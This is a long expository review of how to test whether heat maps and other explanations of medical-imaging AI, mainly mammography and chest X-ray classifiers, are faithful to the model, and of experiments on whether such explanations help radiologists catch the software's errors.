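The doctor who gave the 58-year-old the better of the two explanations admitted that nobody could reliably determine why the software had marked her breast. The doctor could have said more only if someone had tested an explanation and found it true. But an explanation such as "the spiculated edge raised the score" makes two claims, and each can be true or false. One is about the model, that the edge produced the output, and the other is about the patient, that the edge is there and is a sign of cancer. The six views differ on which claim needs to be true. Supporters of the causal view mainly want the claim about the model to be true, while people who only want a location can settle for the claim about the patient.

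### True of the model and true of the patient

| True of the model? | True of the patient? | Example | What the clinician should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The heat map marks a spiculated mass, and the score falls when an engineer replaces the mass with healthy tissue. | Check the mass, and count the flag as support for her own reading. |
| Yes | No | The heat map marks a chest drain, and the classifier did rely on the drain to report a collapsed lung. | Set the score aside, read the image without it and report the fault. |
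| No | Yes | The heat map marks a spiculated mass, but the score came from the texture of one manufacturer's images. | Act on the mass, but don't cite the software as support. |
| No | No | The heat map marks a harmless blood vessel that had no effect on the score. | Ignore the heat map, search the rest of the image, and give the score only the weight its track record earns. |

According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 in images with chest drains but only 0.770 in images without them.

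A radiologist can check the claim about the patient by looking at the X-ray again, and a biopsy can settle it. Testing the claim about the model takes an experiment, which someone has to run before the radiologist starts using the software.

Examining a network's internals doesn't always remove the need for an experiment. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes one component of a chest X-ray model that gave 34.6% of its attention to a corner patch containing the annotation "D CLINO". That was 68 times what the patch would have received if attention were spread evenly, and the lungs received almost none. The component favoured the corner in 123 of 200 images. This is a true account of where the component's attention went, but it doesn't establish whether the model's answer depended on the text, which someone can test by removing the text and running the model again.

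### What a match with a radiologist's outline shows

A heat map that matches a radiologist's outline is plausible but not necessarily faithful, because the outline would be the same whichever classifier the researchers were testing. The outline isn't a perfect record of the disease either. In the chest X-ray data that Saporta and colleagues used, two groups of radiologists had the same instructions, yet one group's outlines typically covered about two thirds as much area as the other's.

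A match between a heat map and a radiologist's box can also be easy to achieve. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, turned heat maps into boxes, then kept each box's size but changed its position by shifting it, placing it at random or centring it. Averaged over eight findings, Grad-CAM's box had an overlap of at least 10% with the radiologist's box in 53% of cases, compared with 36% for the best of the repositioned boxes. Enlarged hearts were so easy to locate that a box in a fixed position could get a perfect score on one measure. On the other seven findings, Grad-CAM clearly beat the repositioned boxes on only two to four, depending on the network and the measure.

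The comparison is possible to pass. On a second dataset, radiologists' own outlines passed it on four to seven findings, while Grad-CAM passed on two or three.

Qiu also built a heat map called PACE, which raised the 53% to 60%. It multiplies the classifier's map by a map from a separate network, which has no information about the classifier and marks anything unusual compared with the same spot in 1,000 other X-rays. This extra information about the patient made the map better at finding disease but worse at explaining the classifier. When Qiu covered patches of the image to find out which ones affected the classifier's score, PACE agreed with the results less well than either of the two standard methods.

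### Deleting and restoring regions

A deletion test checks whether a heat map shows the regions the classifier relied on. The tester removes the regions that the map ranks highest, runs the classifier again, and continues down the ranking until nothing is left. If the map is faithful, the classifier's cancer score should fall early.

Suppose the 58-year-old's mammogram has a score of 0.91 and a tester removes a fifth of the breast image at a time. Map A highlights grainy tissue that no radiologist would find interesting, while Map B highlights the lump. The last column gives the average result of removing regions in random order.

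| Share of the breast removed | Score, map A | Score, map B | Score, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Area under the curve | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The area summarises each column in one number. With scores $s_0$ to $s_5$ and steps of 0.2, it is

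$$\text{area} = 0.2\left(\frac{s_0}{2} + s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4 + \frac{s_5}{2}\right)$$

When regions are removed, a lower area is better. Map B did worse than random order, and removing the lump hardly changed the score, even though the map looks much more sensible than Map A. Map A is faithful, so what it shows should worry the engineers. In an insertion test, the tester instead starts with an empty image and restores the highest-ranked regions first, so a higher area is better.

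Both tests share a weakness with all masking methods. The holes are unlike anything in the classifier's training data and may lower the score themselves. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* measured how much this matters for a breast MRI classifier by removing regions in four ways. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for random order, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, a Grad-CAM variant designed to be more faithful.

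| How the tester removed a region | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painted it black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| Painted it white | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Used the darkest value in the image | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Made the network ignore it | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Black patches disrupted the network's predictions so much, wherever they were placed, that the deletion test could hardly distinguish Grad-CAM from chance. HiResCAM did no better than random order with black patches, but clearly better when the network ignored the removed regions. A manufacturer could therefore make the same heat map pass or fail by choosing how to remove regions.

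Making the network ignore a region avoids leaving holes in the image, but it works only for transformers, which split an image into patches and calculate how much weight to give each one. For convolutional networks, Jaheen filled the removed pixels with values estimated from their neighbours. He measured how much the score fell when he filled in the lesion, then subtracted the average fall from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. This corrects for damage that the filling causes.

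Another remedy is to retrain the network on images with the highlighted regions removed, so that images with holes are no longer outside its training data. Hooker and colleagues did this and found that several heat map methods did little better than a random ranking. But retraining produces a different network, which may use different features from the one that scored the patient's X-ray.

### Planting a shortcut

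Researchers can't check a deletion test against a known answer, because they don't know in advance what the network used. They can create a known answer by planting a shortcut in the training images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one experiment, on estimating the age of children's bones, they pasted the hospital tag "MGH" on the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

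They then checked that the network had really learned the shortcut, using images without the tag that it did not already assign to the tagged class, $j$:

$$\text{reliance} = P\big(f(x \text{ with tag}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

This is the probability that adding the tag changes the network's answer to "before puberty". They counted a network as spoiled if the value was above 0.85 and as clean if it was below 0.1. With a spoiled network and a clean one, they could ask three things about an explanation method:

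- Does it point to the tag when the tag is in the image and the user knows to look for it?
- Do its explanations look different for the spoiled network when the image has no tag, as they would have to if they were to alert someone who doesn't know about the shortcut?
- Does it wrongly point to the tag when the network is clean?

Heat maps could reveal a visible tag or a pattern of stripes to someone who already suspected it, but they worked less well when the shortcut was a slightly blurred background. When the user didn't know about the shortcut, none of the methods reliably revealed it. Heat maps also falsely suggested that clean networks depended on the planted feature. So a heat map that highlights a hospital's marker is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the network relies on the marker. DeGrave and colleagues had better evidence because they also swapped the markers.

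Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, no type of explanation helped them recognise a model that relied on one. With a warning, there was evidence of a benefit only for a method that measures how much a concept named by the user influences the model, and only when the shortcut was visible.

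Later results are somewhat more encouraging. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that works for every type of explanation and concludes that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts. *ICON decomposition* (2026) trained networks to recognise skin cancer from images in which a microscope artefact often accompanied melanoma. Its new method clearly separated the spoiled network from the clean one, while three existing methods showed only subtle and inconsistent differences. The study also checked whether the spoiled network relied on a timestamp that often accompanied the artefact in the test images. A method that blamed the timestamp would be wrong, because the timestamp had never appeared in training.

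Planted shortcuts can also show what happens when engineers train a network to give plausible explanations. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) used pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds, with a coloured square, a telltale background or a colour tint as the shortcut. Some training methods penalised a network when its heat map highlighted areas outside the object. On average, these methods raised the share of the map on the object by up to 14 percentage points, but they raised accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer worked by at most 1.6 points. Showing the network the object alone during training raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The penalty changed the maps more than what the networks relied on. A mammography company that trained its software to keep the heat map on lesions might get a similar result.

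All these experiments test only whether a method finds the shortcut that was planted. A method that finds a pasted tag may miss a difference in image processing, and a real network may have learned both. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* notes that noise spread across an image shows up in a network's earlier layers, whereas a red square shows up in the later ones. Grad-CAM usually reads only the last convolutional layer, so finding the square would be little evidence that it can find the noise. Some shortcuts are also invisible to people, so researchers may not think to plant them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites a study in which networks could predict patients' race from medical images although experts could not see it.

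### When explanation methods disagree

A tester can also apply several explanation methods to the same image and compare the results. The methods may measure different things, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong.

In the earlier mammogram with four regions, covering the calcifications alone didn't change the answer, because the hospital's marker made up for their absence. But when only the mass was visible, uncovering the calcifications changed the answer from "no cancer" to "cancer". A method that deletes one region at a time would therefore correctly show that the calcifications made no difference, while a method that restores regions would correctly show that they did.

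Jaheen's three methods differ in a similar way. Grad-CAM estimates the effect of slightly strengthening the patterns in the last layer. Integrated Gradients adds up the effects of small changes as the image brightens from black. Occlusion blurs one 12.5 mm window at a time. He used all three to test whether heat maps are worse in dense breasts when the cancer types are comparable. Occlusion indicated that they are, with 32% less contrast between lesion and background, while the other two showed no clear difference. When he adjusted for cancer type separately for each method, most of the disagreement disappeared and none showed a significant gap, so part of the disagreement had come from the statistics rather than the networks.

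A deletion test can't always show which of two explanation methods is better either. In the breast MRI study, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout both scored 0.336 when the network ignored the removed regions, although their maps looked noticeably different for scans without a lesion.

Agreement isn't proof of truth. Many heat map methods start from the same gradients, so they can share the same mistake.

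### How seldom researchers run these tests

Pesapane and colleagues graded the 14 mammography studies in their review by how thoroughly each had tested its explanations. Five only showed examples that looked sensible. Seven measured something about the explanations on their own data, and two did so at other sites or on other datasets.

Even those nine studies mostly measured whether the explanation fell on a lesion or matched known features of one. The review lists no deletion tests or planted shortcuts among the measures. It excluded preprints and conference papers, so it doesn't cover all the stricter work, and Jaheen's study appeared after the review's search ended.

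One of the two stronger studies, by Moffett and colleagues, tested the prototype network IAIA-BL at other hospitals. The network still highlighted relevant parts of the lesion, but its accuracy fell on some tasks. A radiologist who judged it only by the regions it highlighted would have missed the drop.

The pattern is similar for other cancers. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026) reviewed 371 studies, of which 193 validated their explanations in some way. The most common method, used in 104 studies, was to ask experts or users, but an expert who says that a heat map looks right has judged only its plausibility. Just 10 studies relied on quantitative measures, though another 74 combined several approaches.

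### What developers would have to report

Lago and colleagues at the FDA have proposed a scorecard that would make such gaps visible. It is a research proposal, not an FDA requirement. The developer would first describe the explanation method, its intended users and task, its known failures, and how they validated it. The scorecard would then report results on four criteria.

| Criterion | What the developer tests |
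|---|---|
| Consistency | whether the explanation stays much the same after small changes to the image, such as a lower radiation dose |
| Plausibility | whether it agrees with what experts marked |
| Fidelity (faithfulness) | whether it reflects what the model used, for example by deleting regions or scrambling the model's weights |
| Usefulness | whether it helps clinicians do the task |

Lago and colleagues tried the first three on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion whose exact position they knew. Changing the radiation dose or rotating the image noticeably changed the heat maps, although the model's accuracy stayed stable. In one example, removing the region that the heat map marked most strongly didn't change the model's prediction.

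Lago and colleagues leave the scorecard's pass marks to each application, but the order of its tests is a bigger problem. They want an explanation method to pass on consistency, then plausibility, then fidelity, before clinicians try it. But a method that correctly revealed a classifier's reliance on a hospital's marker would do badly on plausibility, and a developer might discard it before testing its fidelity. Lago and colleagues recognise that a faithful explanation can be implausible, and their advice to evaluate the two properties independently is better than the order they recommend.

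### Whether there is one true explanation

Even with perfect tests, more than one explanation might pass. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues argue in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) that a model's decision almost never has only one explanation. A complete explanation might consist of the entire model and its training data, which no person could understand. Any explanation that people can read must leave things out, so it can be only approximately correct.

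Mattioli and colleagues say that popular methods rest on different ideas of what a true explanation would be. Plain gradient maps are based on the assumption that a true explanation exists and can be fully calculated. Grad-CAM is also based on the assumption that one exists, but its designers justified their maps by how well they located objects. Integrated Gradients can explain an image only by comparing it with a reference, such as an all-black image, and a different reference can give a different explanation. Mattioli and colleagues therefore doubt that comparing methods with such different assumptions always makes sense.

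An answer can have several true explanations and still have many false ones. In the four-region mammogram, "the mass and the calcifications" and "the mass and the marker" were both true explanations of the answer. "The ordinary tissue" was a false one, and covering that tissue would show it.

The harder dispute is about simplification. Mattioli and Pelillo argue that an explanation can be good enough for a purpose, and that what counts as valid in medicine depends on the clinical task and on who is asking. A map of influential features may be enough to communicate a risk, but a doctor who has to justify an intervention needs to know about causes. They also cite Staffan Norell, who thinks medical explanations should be simple because elaborate ones can obscure what matters, but not so simple that they name one cause where several interact.

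Critics answer that whoever simplifies an explanation also chooses what to hide. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues warn of "fairwashing", in which a selective explanation makes a biased system look fair. Similarly, Rudin objects to imitation models because the user can't tell which cases the simple account gets wrong.

Suppose the 58-year-old's lump scored 91 and the software flags anything above 70. Replacing the lump with healthy tissue lowers the score to 50. Leaving the lump in place but correcting the texture typical of the clinic's X-ray machine lowers the score from 91 to 62. "The software flagged the lump" is then a fair summary for a radiologist who needs to know where to look, but it is badly misleading for a hospital about to buy new machines, because the software might not flag the same lump on images from those machines.

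A simplification is therefore true enough if the part it leaves out would not change the decision someone is about to make. This favours Mattioli and Pelillo's view, but only if the person simplifying knows what she is leaving out, which is a hard condition to meet. A doctor who shortens a BI-RADS report for a patient knows what she has left out, but a company that displays an untested heat map does not, so it can't claim the map is a harmless simplification.

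### What would settle the matter

An experiment can settle a specific claim about a model. If "the lump raised this score" is true, the score will fall when an engineer replaces the lump with realistic healthy tissue, and will fall less when she makes a similar change elsewhere in the breast. If repeated trials with different replacements show this, there is little reason to doubt the claim. "Only the lump mattered" is much harder to establish because it is a claim about every other possible change to the image, and nobody can try them all.

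A product's manufacturer would first have to say what it claims the heat map or box shows. Pesapane and colleagues recommend that researchers do this before testing. If the claim is about the model, the manufacturer could test it by realistically deleting parts of images from each type of scanner. It could also train clean copies of the software and copies spoiled with several planted shortcuts, including some too faint for people to see, and report false alarms as well as misses. It would have to repeat the tests after an update, since a new version may rely on different features.

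Combining tests in this way is practical. Sadanandan and Behzadan covered patches of the image one at a time, compared the heat maps with misplaced boxes, and compared them with radiologists' outlines. The ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three tests, but every vision-language model failed at least one.

A manufacturer might instead claim only that its mark shows where cancer may be. It could then test the marks against known cancers, as Taib and colleagues did, but it should tell radiologists in the instructions that the mark doesn't explain the score.

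## Whether explanations help clinicians catch the AI's mistakes

Explanations that pass all these tests and are true of the model may help a radiologist catch more of the software's mistakes, or they may simply lead her to agree with the software more often. Usefulness to clinicians is the last item on Lago and colleagues' scorecard, and only experiments with clinicians can measure it.

### How wrong advice affects radiologists

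Ten experienced readers from Britain's breast screening programme missed far more cancers when the AI had missed them too. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had them read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with Lunit's software. The researchers deliberately included 14 cases in which the software had failed to mark the cancer and another 14 in which it had marked something harmless.

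On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (about ten cancers) to 39% with it (five or six).

Eye tracking showed that readers paused their gaze slightly less often on these cases, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers, who think readers searched less when the software had not marked the right area. But a fall of about 6% seems small next to the drop in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and dismissed it because it had no mark.

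The AI's marks on mammograms without cancer did less damage. On those 14 mammograms, specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, so readers recalled fewer healthy women. This may be because the software displayed every region that scored at least 10 out of 100, and a low score can be reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, which scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a spot on it for recall without AI, but only two did with AI.

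AI can help radiologists on average and still mislead them when it is wrong. The software in this experiment was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in ordinary screening, so these results don't mean that AI makes radiologists worse overall. In another experiment, reported by RSNA, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women and detected cancer more accurately with AI support.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found an even larger effect in 2023, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with BI-RADS categories that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten categories were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers,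 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

The safeguards RSNA (2023) listed include showing the AI's confidence and making readers feel accountable for their own decisions. Explanations are another possible safeguard, but when software misses a cancer, it usually displays no mark, so a radiologist has no heat map or box to question. She would have one only if the software also explained its negative results, as Chockler and Halpern suggest.

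### Agreeing with the AI and catching its errors

An explanation can make clinicians more accurate without helping them catch a single mistake. Let $p$ be the share of cases in which the AI is right, $a$ the clinicians' accuracy in those cases, and $b$ their accuracy when the AI is wrong. Then

$$\text{overall accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

Anything that persuades clinicians to follow the AI will tend to make them accept more of its correct readings and reject fewer of its wrong ones. If the AI is usually right, overall accuracy goes up even though clinicians are catching fewer errors. Only a rise in the share of wrong readings they reject shows that they are catching more.

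An online experiment in 2022 involved 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays and then saw advice from a supposed AI, which was right six times and wrong twice. Some physicians got a box around the abnormal area. Others got a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar.

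| Share of diagnoses that were correct | With a box | With a typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| When the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference in accuracy between boxes and typical X-rays was statistically significant when the AI's advice was right, but not when it was wrong. If the AI were right in 90% of cases, physicians' overall accuracy would be 85.9% with boxes and 79.4% with typical X-rays. Boxes would give higher accuracy unless the AI was wrong in more than three quarters of cases. But with either explanation, physicians who received wrong advice made the wrong diagnosis about three quarters of the time.

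Physicians also followed advice with a box more quickly, whether or not it was right. They didn't rate it as significantly more useful, so they seem not to have noticed the box's effect on them.

The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind is better than none. It also used no working model. Three radiologists made the boxes and chose the typical X-rays, trying to imitate a good AI, so the explanations for wrong advice were the most sensible an expert could produce. A faithful explanation from a faulty model might have highlighted a chest drain or a hospital's marker. The experiment therefore measured how persuasive explanations are and didn't test whether a faithful one would expose a fault.

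A similar experiment tested marks on chest X-rays with 223 physicians. The marks mainly helped those who were not radiologists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. But *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* states that the physicians received only accurate advice, so they had no AI errors to catch.

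### Two experiments with heat maps on mammograms

The most encouraging result comes from Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan who also led the review of 14 mammography studies. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the experiment. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, then with AI and Grad-CAM heat maps, with at least a month between readings. In 30% of the cases, the researchers secretly changed the AI's recommendation by one BI-RADS-like category.

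Radiologists saw the AI's category before making a decision in half of the altered cases, and after giving their own category in the other half.

| Share of altered cases in which the radiologist followed the wrong advice | AI alone | AI with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown first | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| Advice shown after the radiologist's own reading | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

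The least experienced readers benefited most from heat maps. When they saw the AI's advice first, they followed the wrong category in 41.7% of cases without heat maps and 20.0% with them.

Heat maps appear to have halved how often radiologists followed the AI's wrong advice, but there are reasons for doubt. The heat maps came in the last of three rounds, after the radiologists had seen every image twice and worked with the faulty AI, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Also, for advice shown first, the researchers' adjusted analysis put the fall in the odds of following wrong advice at 44%, while the raw counts imply about 62%.

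A more serious doubt is whether the heat maps matched the altered advice. AuntMinnieEurope mentions changes only to the categories, so the heat maps may still have come from the model's original result. Suppose the model had found a mammogram harmless and the researchers raised the category. The radiologist would have seen a worrying category beside a heat map with no clear focus, and could have guessed that something was wrong. She would get no such clue from a real mistake, because the same faulty calculation would produce both the category and the heat map. Unless the heat maps changed along with the advice, the experiment probably overstates how well they expose real errors.

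In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did not protect radiologists from the AI's mistakes. They recruited 92 radiologists, mostly from Iran and the rest from Europe, to give a BI-RADS category to each breast in 15 mammograms. The radiologists believed they were working with a real AI, but the researchers had written its 30 suggestions and made 8 of them wrong. The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong.

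In one part of the study, some radiologists got no explanation, some could open a heat map, and some could also open a bar chart. The chart showed how much features such as margin, shape and the patient's age had supposedly contributed. The groups made about the same number of errors.

The radiologists opened the heat maps in 83% of the cases where they could. In about half of all cases, they looked at the heat map before the AI's suggestion, perhaps to guide where they looked on the X-ray. They opened the bar chart, which gave an explanation in radiologists' own terms, for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases, so it had little chance to help them.

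The study also shows why telling radiologists to be more sceptical might not work. When they disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time. Other participants watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both, but this made no significant difference.

A senior radiologist drew the heat maps in this experiment by hand, so they could not reveal a fault in a model. The researchers call it a pilot study. They divided the 92 radiologists among seven groups, or about 13 people each if the groups were of similar size, which is too few to rule out a modest benefit.

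### More detail and written reasoning

More detailed explanations can make clinicians less accurate. Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed AI support for diagnosing breast cancer, from a bare suggestion to confidence scores and maps of the tumour's location. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) report in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* that the clinicians were less accurate with the added detail than with the bare suggestion. The detail also made the support harder to understand and had no significant effect on trust.

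Written reasoning did better in a randomised experiment that Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short case description and CT or MRI scans. One group worked alone, and three others got different kinds of advice from the language model GPT-4.

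| Advice from GPT-4 | How often GPT-4 was right | Gain in radiologists' accuracy over working alone |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 15 of 20 cases | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 13 of 20 (first diagnosis listed) | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 cases | 12.2 points |

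The radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation. Length alone can't account for this, because the lists of five diagnoses were slightly longer and helped less.

Better advice may account for some of the 7.2-point advantage. GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when it wrote out its steps, which would add 5 points to the score of a radiologist who always followed its advice. The advantage also has a wide confidence interval, from 0.3 to 14.2 points, and it was no longer significant at the usual 5% level after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics.

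Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct errors. That is plausible for these cases, which came with written findings. One description said that scans had shown a mass behind the eye and many more in the liver, so a radiologist could check the argument for a cancer that had spread against those findings and her own medical knowledge. On a screening mammogram, if software labels a faint edge spiculated, she has to decide whether the edge looks that way, and further explanation may not help her see it.

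### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in who or what produced the explanations, and in how the AI's mistakes arose.

| Experiment | Source of the explanations | Source of the wrong advice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesapane's six radiologists | Grad-CAM | researchers altered the AI's category | the same readers without heat maps, in an earlier round |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | a senior radiologist | researchers wrote it | radiologists with no explanation |
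| The 220 American physicians | three radiologists | radiologists wrote it | boxes against typical X-rays |
| Spitzer and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4's own mistakes | radiologists with no AI, or with other kinds of advice |

An explanation can reveal a mistake only if it tends to look different when the AI is wrong. Suppose software flags 100 women, ten of whom have cancer. The heat map marks something implausible for 45 of the 90 healthy women, but for only one of the ten with cancer. A radiologist who dismissed every flag with an implausible heat map would eliminate half the false alarms and miss one cancer.

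If heat maps were implausible for half the women in both groups, the same rule would miss five cancers. Five of the 50 women still flagged would have cancer, the same 10% as before, so the heat maps would not have helped her tell who had cancer. They also wouldn't help if they always looked sensible, as hand-drawn ones tend to.

Real heat maps for mammograms may be closer to useless than useful for catching the AI's mistakes. In the benchmark by Cerekci and colleagues, Grad-CAM missed the area the radiologist had boxed more than half the time, even for cancers the model had correctly detected, so a heat map in the wrong place is weak evidence that the AI is wrong.

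Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians with a deliberately biased AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians were 61.7% accurate when they saw only the AI's predictions and 63.9% accurate when they also saw explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers warned that clinicians may not be able to guard against a flawed model.

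Together, the experiments give no good reason to rely on heat maps to protect against the AI's mistakes. Pesapane's result is the main exception, but it came from six readers, and the heat maps may have made the errors obvious. The case for written reasoning is somewhat stronger, but the evidence comes from a different task.

### A review of 51 studies

The wider research has the same weakness. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations for medical images. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured it. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect, and one had mixed results.

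Measuring clinicians' trust in the AI is a poor substitute for testing whether they catch its mistakes. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 86% of cases, even though the researchers had deliberately made some of its answers wrong. In the study with mixed results, prototypes and scores for named findings made six clinicians more confident in the AI's predictions, both correct and incorrect.

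Heat maps and similar methods appeared in 37 of the 51 studies. Clinicians often liked them, but the better studies found little effect on diagnosis. In one, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate on brain scans without AI, 87.7% with it, and 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. The last increase was not significant, and 31% of the changes they made after seeing the heat maps were wrong. In another, Grad-CAM heat maps did not change the diagnoses of 45 emergency physicians who saw them during their normal work with patients with suspected COVID-19.

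Ud Din and colleagues consider examples and named findings more promising than heat maps. In the largest study behind this view, which introduced GANterfactual, 118 people saw either counterfactual X-rays or one of two kinds of heat map. Those who saw the counterfactuals understood the AI better, trusted it more and were more satisfied. But the participants were not medical experts, so the result doesn't show that a radiologist would catch more errors.

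The two studies that found a benefit for safety were small, with 10 and 16 clinicians. One showed clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis. The other showed them similar earlier cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both designs made clinicians compare possibilities themselves. The typical X-rays in the experiment with 220 physicians showed only the diagnosis the AI had suggested, which may be why they did little to help physicians catch its mistakes. If so, giving clinicians something that could count against the AI's answer matters more than giving them an example.

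This is still a guess. Ten or fewer clinicians took part in 33 of the 51 studies, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. The study with 118 participants was the only one that randomly assigned people to different explanations and calculated the required sample size in advance.

### How a radiologist can check a flag

In Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the main advice is to read the images before opening the AI's output. The column also tells radiologists to treat a heat map as a prompt to look again and never as reassurance. Applied to the 58-year-old's mammogram, a routine along these lines might be:

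1. The radiologist reads this year's images and the earlier ones, and records a BI-RADS category for each breast.
2. She opens the AI's output. If it has no mark where she saw something suspicious, she doesn't lower her category for that reason.
3. If it marks a spot she hadn't noted, she looks for the spot in both views and in the earlier images, then describes its margin, shape and density in her own words.
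4. If she changes her category, she writes down what in the image changed her mind, such as "a small mass with an indistinct margin, not there two years ago".
5. She logs the disagreement and later compares it with the biopsy or the next mammogram.

Reading the image before seeing the AI's advice does not fully protect radiologists from its mistakes. The radiologists in Pesapane's study followed wrong advice almost as often when they saw it after their own reading as when they saw it before. Many of them evidently gave up a correct answer they had already reached.

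But reading the X-ray first should protect the search for cancer, because the radiologist finishes it before she learns that the software has marked nothing. Studies of computer-aided detection (CAD), mammography software that hospitals adopted long before today's classifiers, support this. In studies cited by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists who saw CAD marks from the start read faster and missed more cancers than those who worked without CAD. A poor CAD system was especially harmful when radiologists used it this way.

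The written record helps with the problem that reading first leaves unsolved. If a radiologist lowers a rating from category 4 to category 2 after seeing a low score, a colleague can see that nothing in the images prompted the change. Reviewers can also use the record to find patterns that no single case would show, such as a run of false alarms after the clinic replaces an X-ray machine. Cancers that both the radiologist and the software missed won't appear in the record unless someone adds them after a later diagnosis.

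Experienced readers may not notice when an update makes familiar software less accurate. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna quoted by Hall, therefore recommends that every hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of images from its own population. All these checks take time, and a clinic that introduced AI to save time may be reluctant to do them. Taib and colleagues' readers already took a median of 34 seconds per case when the screen showed four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds when it showed none.

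### What trial would settle the question

A decisive trial would use the software's own mistakes and the explanations that it really produces. It would randomly assign radiologists to one of three displays:

- the score and a plain mark;
- the score, the mark and an explanation that has passed tests of faithfulness;
- the score, the mark and an equally convincing explanation made without using the model.

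The last display would work like a placebo. If radiologists caught more errors with the faithful explanation than with the placebo, its faithfulness would have made the difference. If both helped equally, the benefit probably came from looking at the image again, and a simple reminder to do so might work as well. If radiologists caught fewer errors with each explanation than with the plain mark, the explanations would be making the AI's mistakes more persuasive.

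The main results would be the share of the AI's errors that radiologists corrected and the share of its correct answers that they overruled. Researchers would have to report these separately for missed cancers and false alarms, since Taib and colleagues found such different effects for the two.

Such a trial would need many errors. Suppose radiologists correct 30% of the AI's errors with a plain mark, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for the number of errors in each group is

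$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.3\times0.7+0.4\times0.6\big]}{(0.4-0.3)^2} \approx 353$$

The true number would be higher, because decisions by the same radiologist tend to be similar. Pesapane's experiment had 180 decisions on wrong advice in each condition, all from the same six people.

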